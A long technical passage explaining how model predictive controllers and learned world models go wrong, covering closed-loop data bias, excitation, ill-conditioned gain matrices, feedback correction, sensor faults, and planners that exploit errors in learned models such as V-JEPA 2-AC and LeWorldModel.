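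The forecasting model is usually a linear response model. Suppose that opening a steam valve by one point raises a temperature by 0.2 degrees after one minute, 0.5 after two and 0.6 from the third minute on. To forecast the effect of a plan, the controller scales this response by the size of each move, shifts it to the time of the move, and adds the responses together. If the plan opens the valve by two points now and closes it by one point a minute later, the forecast temperature is above its starting value by 0.4 degrees after one minute, 0.8 after two, 0.7 after three and 0.6 from the fourth minute on. An industrial controller needs a response like this for every input that affects an output, and each response often has 30 to 120 coefficients.

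Engineers then test the controller on a simulated plant. Next, they connect it to the real plant with the loop open, so it receives live measurements and makes forecasts but can't adjust anything. If the forecasts hold up, they close the loop and let the controller act. Darby and colleagues say this commissioning phase takes two to three weeks and estimate that 50–70% of its effort still goes into the models. After a major change to the plant, the engineers have to test again.

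Engineers don't trust a model built from plant test data beyond the range of the test. Qin and Badgwell explain that such a model mainly interpolates between data points. Outside that range, a linear model continues in a straight line even if the plant's response doesn't. In the products they surveyed, the neural networks' forecasts can flatten outside the range of the training data, so changing an input seems to have no effect. One product, Aspen Target, computes a confidence index for its network and gradually switches to a linear model when the index is low. Models built from physics and chemistry hold over a wider range but cost more to develop. Qin and Badgwell also found no tool that could determine whether a test had produced enough data, so engineers generally tested for longer than they needed to.

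### Why operating records mislead

Most plants already have years of data, because they continuously record measurements to monitor safety and performance. Fitting a model to these records would save the cost of a separate test. But Automatic Control Linköping's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) explains that a controller was normally running when the data were recorded, so the plant's inputs depended on the disturbances.

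Take a plant whose output is $y=2u+d$, where $u$ is the action and $d$ is a disturbance that nobody measures. Raising $u$ by 1 raises $y$ by 2. An existing controller tries to keep $y$ near zero by setting $u=-0.5y$. Putting this into the first equation gives $y=-y+d$, so $y=d/2$ and $u=-d/4$. Three records might look like this:

| Disturbance $d$ (not recorded) | Action $u$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
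| 4 | −1 | 2 |
| −8 | 2 | −4 |
| 12 | −3 | 6 |

Every record lies on the line $y=-2u$. A predictor fitted to the records matches them perfectly but gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. More records don't help, because they lie on the same line.

The model $y=-2u$ forecasts the plant exactly under its old controller but fails when something else chooses $u$. Suppose a new controller uses this model to bring $y$ to 2 when $d$ is 0. It chooses $u=-1$, and the output goes to −2. If it then makes the usual correction, adding the gap between measurement and forecast to its next forecast, it chooses −3 and gets −6, then −7 and gets −14. Frequent measurement makes up for many faults in a model, but here each correction doubles the error until the valve reaches its limit.

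Control engineers knew the general result by the 1970s. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) shows that when a plant is under feedback, some common fitting methods return the inverse of the feedback instead of the plant's own behavior. If the controller sets $u=-Fy$, the fit is $-1/F$. In the example, $F$ is 0.5, so the fit is −2.

#### Adding excitation

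The remedy is excitation, meaning deliberate variation in the input that doesn't depend on the disturbances. Let the controller set $u=r-Fy$, where an engineer or a random number generator chooses $r$. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture on closed-loop data, gives a formula for what a naive fit then converges to at each frequency. For a plant without delays, like the one above, it reduces to

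$$\hat G \;\to\; \frac{G\,R-F\,D}{R+F^2D},$$

where $G$ is the true effect of the action, $R$ is the variance of the added signal $r$, and $D$ is the variance of the disturbance. With $R=0$ the result is $-1/F$, as before. With $G=2$ and $F=0.5$, the fit is 0 when $R$ is a quarter of $D$, 1.2 when they are equal, and about 1.76 when $R$ is four times $D$. A little excitation therefore isn't enough for a naive fit. At the point where the fit is 0, the predictor ignores the action altogether, as BCOOLER's early networks often did.

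An engineer who has recorded $r$ can estimate the effect of $u$ on $y$ much better. In the example, raising $r$ by 1 raises $u$ by 0.5 and $y$ by 1, and dividing the change in $y$ by the change in $u$ gives 2, the correct value. The disturbance averages out because it had no influence on $r$. This works even when $R$ is small, though a weaker signal takes more data to distinguish from the noise.

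Changing the controller can also supply the missing information. Gustavsson and colleagues treat a plant in which the action takes effect one step later. To use illustrative numbers, suppose that output $y$ and action $u$ give a next output of $0.9y+0.4u$ plus noise, and the controller sets $u=-0.5y$. On average, the output then shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step. But the model $0.5y-0.4u$ also gives 0.7, with the opposite sign for the action, and no amount of data from this controller can separate the two, even if the engineers know the controller's formula. If they switch to $u=-0.25y$ for a while, the first model forecasts shrinkage to 0.8 and the second to 0.6, so the engineers can tell from the records which is right.

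The usual error estimates may not reveal a bad fit. In the Linköping exercise, which supplies 10,000 samples from a plant under feedback, one standard method finds a peak in the plant's response that doesn't exist, with low estimated uncertainty. Even with excitation in the data, a model with the right structure for the plant differed greatly from the true system until it included a description of how the disturbance behaves over time.

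Engineers can also excite the process while a controller protects it. Darby and colleagues report growing use of tests in which a preliminary controller stays on while random binary moves vary the inputs. In one version, the controller acts only when it forecasts that an output will leave its permitted range. Such a test needs a rough initial model, taken from an earlier controller or the pretest.

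### Three hours of exploration in a data center

A 2018 Google experiment on a working server floor compared a model built from data gathered through deliberate exploration with one built from routine records. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes the controller, which ran dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. It had to keep the temperature and air pressure along the servers near their targets while using little power and water.

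The model started out predicting no change in anything. For three hours, the software moved every fan and valve in a random walk. At each 30-second step it drew a random change $v$ for each setting and applied

$$u_{t+1}=\max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t+v)\big), \qquad v\sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta).$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and the cap $\Delta$ protected the hardware from large jumps. Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually if there are no past records. The walk didn't respond to the temperatures, so the data contained no feedback from them.

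The linear model forecast each reading from the last five steps of nearby readings and settings, together with the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. Because the floor had a regular layout, many units could share one set of coefficients, which reduced the data needed. The controller optimized a new plan of about 1,200 settings every 30 seconds.

Lazic and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to three datasets and used each resulting model to control cooling on a data center floor for about a day. The costs below combine power and water in arbitrary units and cover only the readings near target.

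| Data for the model | Share of readings near target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records under the old local controllers | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of acting on the best current model | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The controller built from the week of records cost 7% more to run and was near its targets less often than the one built from the exploration, even though the records contained 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could forecast the air temperature from the water temperature and learn little about the valve.

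The last row matters most for an AI system that learns from its own choices. At every step, the software fitted a model to all the data so far and applied the best action according to that model, without exploration. Using the resulting model led to a 27% higher control cost than using the one from random exploration. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A controller that always acts as if its current estimate were true can settle on a wrong model, because it may never try the actions that would show the error.

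The comparison is weakened by the fact that the models ran on different days, and a reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the work, pointed out that the incoming water was at quite a different temperature for the third model. When Lazic and colleagues separated the results by water temperature and server load, the exploration model was cheapest in all four groups. But before they removed the off-target readings, it cost almost the same as the model from routine records, 115.9 against 116.6. The routine records from this floor produced a somewhat worse controller, but not a backward one like that in the example above.

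They also compared a day of MPC using the exploration model with a week of the old local control, with the same targets. MPC scored 116.7 on the control objective, where lower is better, and local control scored 142.2. Local control did better when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. The financial saving from MPC was smaller, about 6%, or about 9% when MPC controlled the temperature at the servers directly, which the old controllers couldn't do. Setting up the cooling for a new floor had typically taken weeks.

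### Observing an action and imposing it

The wrong-sign example contains two different forecasts. Someone who reads in the records that $u$ was 1 should expect $y$ to be −2, because the old controller chose 1 only when the disturbance had pushed the output down. Someone who sets $u$ to 1 should expect $y$ to be 2 if the disturbance averages zero. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

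$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid u=1\,]=-2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,y\mid do(u=1)\,]=2.$$

The argmax loop needs the second kind of forecast. Training a predictor on passively collected records, such as web text or video, rewards it for the first kind, since the records often omit people's reasons for choosing their actions. Hospital records might show more deaths among patients who received an intensive treatment simply because doctors gave it to the sickest.

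Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report, analyzed this problem for sequence models, the family that includes language models. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Let $\theta$ be the prize's location, with both locations equally likely. For either box $a$, the two forecasts are

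$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid \theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1,$$

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid \theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12 .$$

The first formula uses $P(\theta\mid a)$ because the expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. The second keeps the original $P(\theta)$ because a choice made without the expert's knowledge provides no such evidence. An argmax loop that used the first forecast would choose a box worth 50% of the prize's value on average over a guaranteed 80%.

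The mistake can build up over a series of actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, where an imperfect expert chose the best machine 60% of the time. A model imitated the expert for 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. When it treated its earlier choices as the expert's, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on the best machine in only one of the three runs shown. When it treated those choices as its own and learned only from the payouts, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. They call the error a delusion and show that more of the same data doesn't remove it. They note that it becomes negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

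Control engineers avoid this delusion by treating an action as a setting from outside the model, so the controller's choice of action doesn't count as evidence about the plant. But this convention doesn't correct a model fitted to feedback data. In the wrong-sign example, the engineer can write $u$ as an outside setting and still get −2 from the fit.

Training after pretraining seems to change how a language model processes its own output. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that pretraining gives a model no reason to represent the consequences of what it writes, because its output never affects what it reads next. They compared how certain models were about the next word when reading different texts. Each of five models with further training was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same prompts. A base model,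 which had only pretraining, showed no difference. In a model whose training stages they could test separately, the effect appeared with the first stage after pretraining.

A model that treats its own words as actions must distinguish them from other people's words, and these results suggest that trained models do. But the experiments only measured how certain the models were about the next word. They didn't test whether a model stops using its own statements as evidence about the world, or whether it correctly forecasts the effects of its actions.

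### The case for action-conditioned world models

Many world models take an action as an input, and researchers often describe them as causal from the start. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, defines a conventional world model as one that gives the distribution of the next state when an action is imposed. On this view, observational forecasting is a problem for predictors of passive text and video, but not for models trained on actions and their results.

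*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which an ordinary network can learn the correct effects of actions from logged data. If the model receives the full state along with the action, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome, then the forecast is the same whether the action is observed or imposed. The network then needs no special causal methods, as long as the data cover the relevant actions and states.

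*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses two small constructions to show why both conditions are needed. In the first, the logs contain only action 0, which always leads to outcome 0, so they don't show whether action 1 would lead to outcome 0 or outcome 1. In the second, a demonstrator sees the result of a coin toss that the logs leave out, chooses action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and always gets an outcome equal to the action. The logs contain each action half the time and are identical whether the action or the coin causes the outcome. But imposing action 1 produces outcome 1 every time if the action is the cause, and half the time if the coin is.

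For self-driving cars, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states the requirement that the driver's logged action must carry no information about the world beyond what the recorded history already contains. A driver who brakes for a child outside the camera's view violates this requirement.

Poor data coverage causes failures even in simple simulated tasks. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested world models trained on recordings of experts. In one task the expert pushes a block into position, so whenever the block is far away, the recorded action moves toward it. A model can predict these recordings well by learning what the expert usually does next and ignoring the action in its input. The paper then tested the models on new goals, such as avoiding the block, which required only familiar positions and movements in new combinations. Models of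 several designs failed on these goals, both in their forecasts and when an MPC planner used them to choose actions. Some of the failures remained when the models received exact positions instead of images, so errors in interpreting images can't explain them all.

Passive video also usually lacks a record of the actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model trained on it averages over whatever the people or machines in the video tended to do. Developers can train the model further on a smaller set of recordings that include the actions, as Meta did for its robot model V-JEPA 2-AC. Another approach is to infer the missing actions from the changes between frames. But according to *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), the inferred actions also encode features of the scene and the background,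 which a robot can't control.

The most direct solution is to run experiments, as engineers do in a plant test. *Do-JEPA* (2026) starts a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action, and trains a model to predict the difference between the two futures. This reduced the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% compared with a model trained on the same data without that objective. Training from scratch with this objective made the model's ordinary forecasts less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, and neither a refinery nor a conversation with a customer can be reset that way.

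*WhatIf* proves that ordinary logs can't determine what would have happened in a particular past case under a different action, even when they determine the distribution of outcomes for every action. A planner that ranks actions by their average forecast value doesn't need that information.

General predictors such as language models have one advantage over a model fitted to plant records, because much of their training text describes experiments and mechanisms. A language model may have learned from this text that opening a steam valve raises the temperature, even if a plant's own records suggest the opposite. Training a model on the results of its actions in a test environment adds more experimental data. How well all this carries over to new actions has to be measured. Accuracy on ordinary text isn't enough evidence, because a model can fit its data perfectly, as $y=-2u$ fits the plant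 records, and still mispredict the effects of new actions.

The plant test is hard to copy when the action space is open-ended, because nobody can try every possible action a dozen times and undo it afterward. Randomized trials can measure the effects of some actions, such as changes to a website, but for most of the others the forecast has to be based on similar actions that people have already tried.

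## How search magnifies model errors and how measurement corrects them

Even a careful plant test leaves small errors in a model. When a controller searches that model for the best action, a 4% error in one of the model's numbers can produce a large move in the wrong direction. Feedback can correct much larger errors, because the controller keeps comparing its forecasts with what the plant does. Which effect is stronger depends on the plant, the sensors, and how much damage a wrong move does before the next measurement.

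### A small error and a large move

Suppose two valves each affect two temperatures. In the model, opening either valve by one unit raises the first temperature by 1 degree. The second temperature rises by 1 degree per unit of the first valve and 1.02 degrees per unit of the second. Engineers collect these numbers in a gain matrix, with one row for each output:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

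Opening the first valve by 0.1 raises both temperatures by 0.1. Raising only the second temperature by 0.1 takes much larger valve movements, because the valves have to cancel each other's effect on the first temperature. Closing the first valve by one unit and opening the second by one unit does this, but raises the second temperature by only 0.02. The only exact solution is therefore to move the valves by $(-5, 5)$, with a forecast change of $-5+5=0$ for the first temperature and $-5+1.02\times5=0.1$ for the second.

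If the last gain is really 0.98, the second temperature changes by $-5+0.98\times5=-0.1$. The temperature moves in the wrong direction, even though the valve moves are 50 times as large as the intended change. The optimizer has solved its problem correctly, but the solution relies on a small difference between two large effects, and a small error in either can reverse the sign of that difference.

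Engineers call such a problem ill-conditioned. The condition number measures its severity. It is the size of the plant's response to the most effective combination of moves divided by the size of its response to the least effective combination of the same size, and for $M$ it is about 200. Qin and Badgwell give the real example of neighboring trays in a distillation column, because the trays' temperatures respond to the available inputs in almost the same way. They stress that the difficulty comes from the plant, so any control method would face it.

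Darby and colleagues describe how model errors affect the part of the controller that picks steady operating targets. A model fitted to data may include an independent way to move the plant that doesn't exist in reality, and the optimizer may then "exploit fictitious degrees of freedom". This usually happens when the most effective inputs have reached their limits and the optimizer has to use weaker ones. The resulting moves can be large enough to make the plant cycle or become unstable.

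The problem gets worse with size, because a larger matrix contains more small blocks that might be ill-conditioned. The matrix for a plant with 10 inputs and 10 outputs contains 2,025 two-by-two blocks. The matrix for the olefins plant, with 603 outputs and 283 inputs, contains about 7 billion, although in many of them the inputs probably don't affect the outputs at all.

An ordinary plant test also measures the weak combinations least accurately. Stepping one valve at a time shows gains of about 1, and noise can easily hide the difference of 0.02 between them. Darby and colleagues explain that to see the weak response, engineers need to move several inputs together in a designed pattern. In a distillation column, for example, the separation hardly changes unless both the liquid returned at the top and the heat supplied at the bottom change a lot.

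### What industrial controllers do about it

One remedy is to ignore the weak combinations. The commercial controller RMPCT breaks its gain matrix into independent directions, discards those in which the plant's response falls below a threshold, and optimizes over the rest. In the two-valve example, it would open both valves by about 0.025, which raises both temperatures by about 0.05. The first temperature ends 0.05 too high and the second 0.05 too low, but these errors are about the same whether the last gain is 1.02 or 0.98. Qin and Badgwell point out that discarding a response smaller than the model's uncertainty may do little harm.

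The compromise depends on the weights the engineer has given the outputs. If the first temperature has a much larger weight than the second, the controller holds the first near its target and lets the second drift from its own.

DMC-plus and several other products penalize moves instead. If the two-valve controller minimizes the squared misses plus 0.01 times the squared moves, it moves the valves by about $-0.02$ and $0.07$, and both temperatures again rise by about 0.05. The penalty discourages large moves but doesn't rule out any combination of moves. When Qin and Badgwell wrote, they knew of no method for choosing a penalty that would protect every block of a large matrix.

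Engineers can also edit the model. If they judge that the difference between gains of 1 and 1.02 is only noise, they set both to 1, which leaves the optimizer no difference to exploit. They find such cases by analyzing blocks of the matrix by hand, which is slow. Darby and colleagues are not fully satisfied with this method or with automatic thresholds, which can have unexpected effects.

Checking the whole matrix once, before the controller goes live, isn't enough, because the problem the controller has to solve can change from one minute to the next as valves reach their limits, operators take variables out of service and sensors fail. The commercial controller IDCOM-M therefore included a supervisor that screened each new problem for ill-conditioning.

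The supervisor's designers tested it on a simulated catalytic cracking unit in a refinery. The controller adjusted two oil flows and an air flow to control the flue gas's composition and temperature and the catalyst bed's temperature. When the oxygen analyzer failed, only the two temperatures remained, and they responded to the inputs in very similar ways. The supervisor detected this and controlled only the flue gas temperature, which the engineers had given priority. With the supervisor turned off, the controller made erratic moves after the same failure. Losing one measurement had turned a well-behaved control problem into a badly behaved one, although the plant and the model had not changed.

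#### Why linear programs jump between corners

Some controllers choose their steady-state targets with a linear program, in which profit and limits are both linear. If a change to the plan raises profit, more of the same change raises it further until the plan reaches a limit. An optimum therefore lies at a corner where several limits meet, and a tiny change in the model can make a different corner the best one.

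Suppose a plant can process two feeds that earn the same profit per barrel and both need cooling. The second feed needs 1 unit of cooling per barrel, and 10 units are available. If the model's estimate for the first feed is 1.01 units per barrel, the best plan is 10 barrels of the second feed and none of the first. If the estimate falls to 0.99, the best plan is about 10.1 barrels of the first and none of the second. The optimizer replaces the entire feed for a gain of about 1%, and it switches again each time the estimate crosses 1.

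Filtering the measurements or penalizing changes in the target reduces the jumping, but according to Qin and Badgwell it also slows the response to real disturbances. Most of the products they surveyed instead use quadratic programs, whose optimum can lie between corners and usually moves gradually. A third approach accounts for uncertainty in the gains during the optimization. No vendor had put it into a product at the time of the survey, and Darby and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case tends to make the controller too cautious the rest of the time.

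### How measurement corrects a wrong model

The usual correction in industry is simple enough to analyze exactly. Take one input and one output that responds fully within a step. The true output is $y_k=gu_k+d$, where $g$ is the true gain and $d$ is a constant disturbance that the model leaves out. The model forecasts $mu_k$. After each step the controller computes the gap between the measurement and the forecast,

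$$b_k=y_k-mu_k,$$

and adds it to its next forecast, which becomes $mu_{k+1}+b_k$. It then chooses the action that brings this forecast to the target $r$:

$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\frac{r-y_k}{m}.$$

Putting this action into the equation for the true output gives $y_{k+1}=y_k+\frac{g}{m}(r-y_k)$. If $e_k=r-y_k$ is the distance from the target, then

$$e_{k+1}=\Big(1-\frac{g}{m}\Big)e_k .$$

The disturbance has dropped out, so the controller can remove its effect without an estimate of its size. The distance shrinks to zero only if the factor in parentheses lies between $-1$ and 1, so $g/m$ must lie between 0 and 2. With a perfect model, the controller reaches the target in one step. With a model that has twice the true gain, the distance halves at each step, and with one that has ten times the true gain, it still shrinks to zero, but slowly. If the true gain is more than twice the model's, each correction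 overshoots by more than the last.

If the model has the wrong sign, every correction makes the error worse. The backward model from passive records has a ratio of $-1$, so the error in that example doubled each time.

The same formula shows why ill-conditioning is dangerous. In the two-valve example, the ratio for changing the second temperature alone is the true difference between the gains divided by the modeled difference of 0.02. The table shows how this ratio depends on the true value of the last gain.

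| True last gain | Change after the first move (target 0.1) | Ratio $g/m$ | Distance from target after each further correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Grows by half and changes sign |
| 1.03 | 0.15 | 1.5 | Halves and changes sign |
| 1.02 | 0.10 | 1 | Already zero |
| 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |
| 0.98 | −0.10 | −1 | Doubles |

With one valve and one temperature, feedback can correct the model's error if the true gain is between zero and twice the modeled value. Here the last gain must be between 1.00 and 1.04, within about 2% of the modeled value.

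If the controller adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared move, the factor becomes $1-gm/(m^2+\lambda)$, and the upper limit on $g/m$ rises from 2 to $2(1+\lambda/m^2)$. The lower limit stays at zero, so if the model's gain has the wrong sign, the controller still moves the wrong way, and a larger penalty only slows it down. In the two-valve example with a last gain of 0.98, a penalty of 0.01 makes the error grow by about 1% per step instead of doubling. At one step per minute, the operators would have more than an hour before the error doubled.

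The correction also treats the gap as a constant offset in the output. When the disturbance enters at the input, such as when a furnace's fuel burns hotter than usual, the controller responds slowly. Richer disturbance models fix this, but Darby and colleagues reported that the simple offset was still widely used.

#### What the formula takes for granted

The effect of an action has to show up promptly, or at least when the model predicts it will. Suppose the gain is exactly right but every action takes effect one step later than the model predicts. The controller makes a move, measures no change and makes the same move again. When both moves have taken effect, the output has overshot by the full amount of the original error. The distance from the target runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats forever. A controller whose model includes the delay can avoid this by waiting, but it can't check its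 action against a measurement until the delay has passed.

The controller also has to be able to undo its errors. A ratio of 1.5 satisfies the formula, and the error dies out, but the first move overshoots the target by half the original distance. If an overshoot makes a reactor five degrees too hot, the controller can cool it, but can't repair a pipe that burst while it was overheating.

Finally, the measurement has to be accurate. Suppose the sensor reads $y+s$ instead of $y$. The controller still brings the reading to the target $r$, and the true output settles at $r-s$. The formula for the measured error doesn't change, so the readings show perfect control while the plant runs $s$ away from the target. An action that alters the sensor would have the same result.

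#### Sensor faults

Qin and Badgwell found that most commercial controllers detected a sensor that had failed completely and gave readings outside preset limits. They generally didn't detect a sensor that was biased or slowly drifting, as long as its readings stayed in the normal range. If a thermometer drifts upward by 0.1 degree a day, the controller cools the process by the same amount, and after a month the process is 3 degrees too cold. Someone has to notice the error from other evidence, such as a laboratory sample or a second thermometer.

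DMC-plus and RMPCT shut down when a critical sensor fails completely. If the sensor isn't critical, they keep running and use the model's forecast in place of the measurement. The gap between measurement and forecast is then always zero, so nothing corrects the model's errors on that variable. RMPCT stops controlling the variable if the sensor doesn't return within a set time. Some instruments, such as chemical analyzers, deliver a new result only every few intervals. Controllers reuse the last correction between results and stop controlling the variable if too many intervals pass without a new result.

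These rules limit how long the controller may act on its forecasts alone. They are easy to write for a refinery because the engineers know which sensor measures which variable and how often it should report. When a predictor recommends a business strategy, the first relevant measurement may not arrive for a year, and even then it may be unclear which forecast was wrong.

### Learned world models

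Researchers noticed years ago that optimizing a plan against a learned model can produce plans that work only in the model. They compared such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes an early remedy from Boney and colleagues, who trained a second network on recorded behavior and penalized plans that didn't resemble that behavior. Current world models are much better, and several now control simulated or real robots in an MPC loop. In their results, feedback corrects some model errors and search exploits others.

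#### V-JEPA 2-AC

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to turn images into representations, which are lists of numbers that summarize what the images show. They then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to forecast how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

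The user gives the system a picture of the goal. At each step the system searches for the movement whose predicted result has the representation closest to that of the goal picture, makes that movement, takes a new picture and searches again. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which draws 800 random movements, scores them with the model, keeps the best ones, and draws the next 800 from a distribution fitted to those. After 10 rounds the system carries out the average of the final distribution. Choosing one movement takes 16 seconds.

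Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data and the model's forecasts for them were less reliable. Like the rate limits on a refinery valve, this limit keeps the search close to movements the model predicts more reliably and guarantees a new measurement before the arm has gone far.

The success rates below combine 10 trials in each laboratory. Octo is a robot model trained to imitate recorded behavior without planning.

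| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Feedback probably explains much of the perfect score on reaching. In one test the correct movement was 0.1 along one axis, but the model's forecast cost was lowest at about 0.05. A single move based on that forecast would leave the arm halfway to its goal. In the formula above, $g/m$ is about 0.5. If that ratio held, the system could halve the remaining distance after each new picture. In the three reaching tasks shown in the paper, the arm got steadily closer and finished within 4 cm of the goal.

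Grasping is less forgiving because an attempt can fail before the next correction if the gripper misses the rim of the cup or isn't open wide enough for the box. The pick-and-place scores are higher than the grasping scores, even though picking something up includes grasping it. The two intermediate goal pictures the system received for the pick-and-place tasks may have helped. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there were only 20 trials per task.

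The position of the camera caused another kind of error. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model could not reliably tell which direction in the picture a command would move the arm. If each movement aims to cover the whole remaining distance but goes off at an angle $\theta$, the new distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the old one, so feedback can correct the error only when $\theta$ is below 60 degrees. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked in all their experiments, so the success rates don't measure how well the system would work with a randomly placed camera.

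They also ran the same loop with Cosmos, a video-generation model from Nvidia, in one of the laboratories. It reached the target position in 80% of trials but never grasped the cup or picked up and placed either object. Each movement took four minutes to compute, even though the search tried only 80 candidates per round instead of 800. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the quality of the model from the amount of search.

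#### LeWorldModel

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 15 million parameters, that learns its representation and its forecasts together from recorded images and actions. A known risk of this approach is collapse, in which the network maps every image to the same representation. Its forecasts are then always perfect but useless, because every plan appears to reach the goal. LeWorldModel avoids collapse with a penalty that spreads the representations out.

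LeWorldModel's main test is Push-T, a simulated task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner draws 300 action sequences in each of up to 30 rounds, so it scores up to 9,000 plans. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 92% for a model built on a large pretrained image network and 78% for an earlier model that, like LeWorldModel, learned everything from the recordings.

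The planner got little feedback. Each plan covered 25 time steps, and the system carried out all of them before observing the result. Each test was limited to 50 time steps, so the system could plan only twice. The forecasts must have been good over the whole sequence, at least in the situations tested. These were favorable because each goal came from the same recording as the starting position, 25 time steps later. The model had learned from similar recordings, and a solution close to them always existed.

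The result depended heavily on how the planner searched. Maes and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy method with gradient methods, which compute how the forecast cost changes with each action and adjust the actions to lower it. The best of these, Adam, succeeded 84% of the time and the simplest only 26%. The success rates alone don't show whether failures came from an optimizer too weak to find the plan with the best forecast or from a strong optimizer finding a plan whose forecast was wrong.

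LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals on the easiest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Maes and colleagues suggest that the spreading penalty is poorly suited to such a simple environment. But they could read the dot's position from the representation almost perfectly, which suggests that the forecasts or the planning caused the poor result.

Another possible explanation is the way the planner scores outcomes. It minimizes the distance between two representations, and *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distance may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal. The paper's method, which changes how the representations are arranged, succeeded more often than LeWorldModel on both manipulation and navigation tasks. With this kind of error, the planner can forecast an outcome correctly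 but score it wrongly.

The representation can also leave things out. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel's penalty prevents collapse but allows the network to omit physical information needed for planning. Also training the network to predict physical quantities improved its planning. In Maes and colleagues' own test with a robot arm moving a cube, they could recover the cube's position from the representation almost exactly, but hardly anything about its orientation. This did no harm in that task because it didn't require a particular orientation.

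If the network ignored which way the cube was facing, feedback would fail in a task where orientation mattered. The system uses the same network to plan and to interpret each new camera image, so both the forecast and the measurement would omit the orientation, and they would agree even when the cube faced the wrong way. A drifting thermometer has the same effect in a refinery, but a second thermometer can reveal the drift, whereas a second camera feeding the same network would also miss the orientation.

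#### Plans that work only in the model

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measures how often search finds a plan that works and then replaces it with one that fails. It runs the cross-entropy method and a related sampling method on published world models and tests the plan from each round of the search. Among the problems that the plan from at least one round would have solved, it counts how many the final plan fails. In the three cases reported, the final plan failed 52%, 16% and 7% of these problems, although it had been optimized the most and so should usually be the best. Keeping the actions within a permitted range lowered the first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%.

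Chance may explain part of these rates. If every round had an independent 50% chance of producing a working plan, almost every problem would be solved in some round, yet the final plan would fail on half of them even if the planner exploited no model errors. But successive rounds are very similar, so chance can explain less than it would if they were independent. The paper also found that the world models could not identify the bad plans, so the planner can't filter them out by running the model on them again.

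Gradient methods are particularly risky because attackers use the same calculation to construct adversarial examples. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how such planners move into situations that the training data rarely or never covered. The model's forecasts there are poor, and small errors build up as it forecasts further ahead. The paper proposes correcting the trajectories that the planner produces, adding them to the training data and retraining the model. This resembles a plant test aimed at the conditions in which the controller will operate.

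Learning from the planner's own choices does not guarantee a good model, as the higher costs in Google's cooling experiment showed. The method also needs the true result of each bad plan. A simulator can supply that result safely, but in the real world someone might have to carry out the bad plan to get it.

Adding safety objectives to the search doesn't solve the problem, because they rely on the same model's forecasts. In the design that LeCun recommends, the planner adds a guardrail cost for each forecast state to the cost of the task. If the model mistakenly forecasts that a dangerous plan is harmless, the guardrail cost is low and won't steer the search away from it. A check that uses separate information, such as a pressure switch that shuts off a pump, doesn't have this weakness.

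### Stronger search and errors that can't be undone

A search that compares more plans or optimizes each one further is more likely to find an excellent plan if one exists. It is also more likely to find a plan that the model overrates. How fast this risk grows depends on the kind of errors the model makes.

Suppose every plan is equally good, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking of 100 plans will then look about 2.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 3.9 points better, so the overestimate grows much more slowly than the number of plans searched. If the plans' real quality varies more than the model's errors do, searching more plans is usually worth it.

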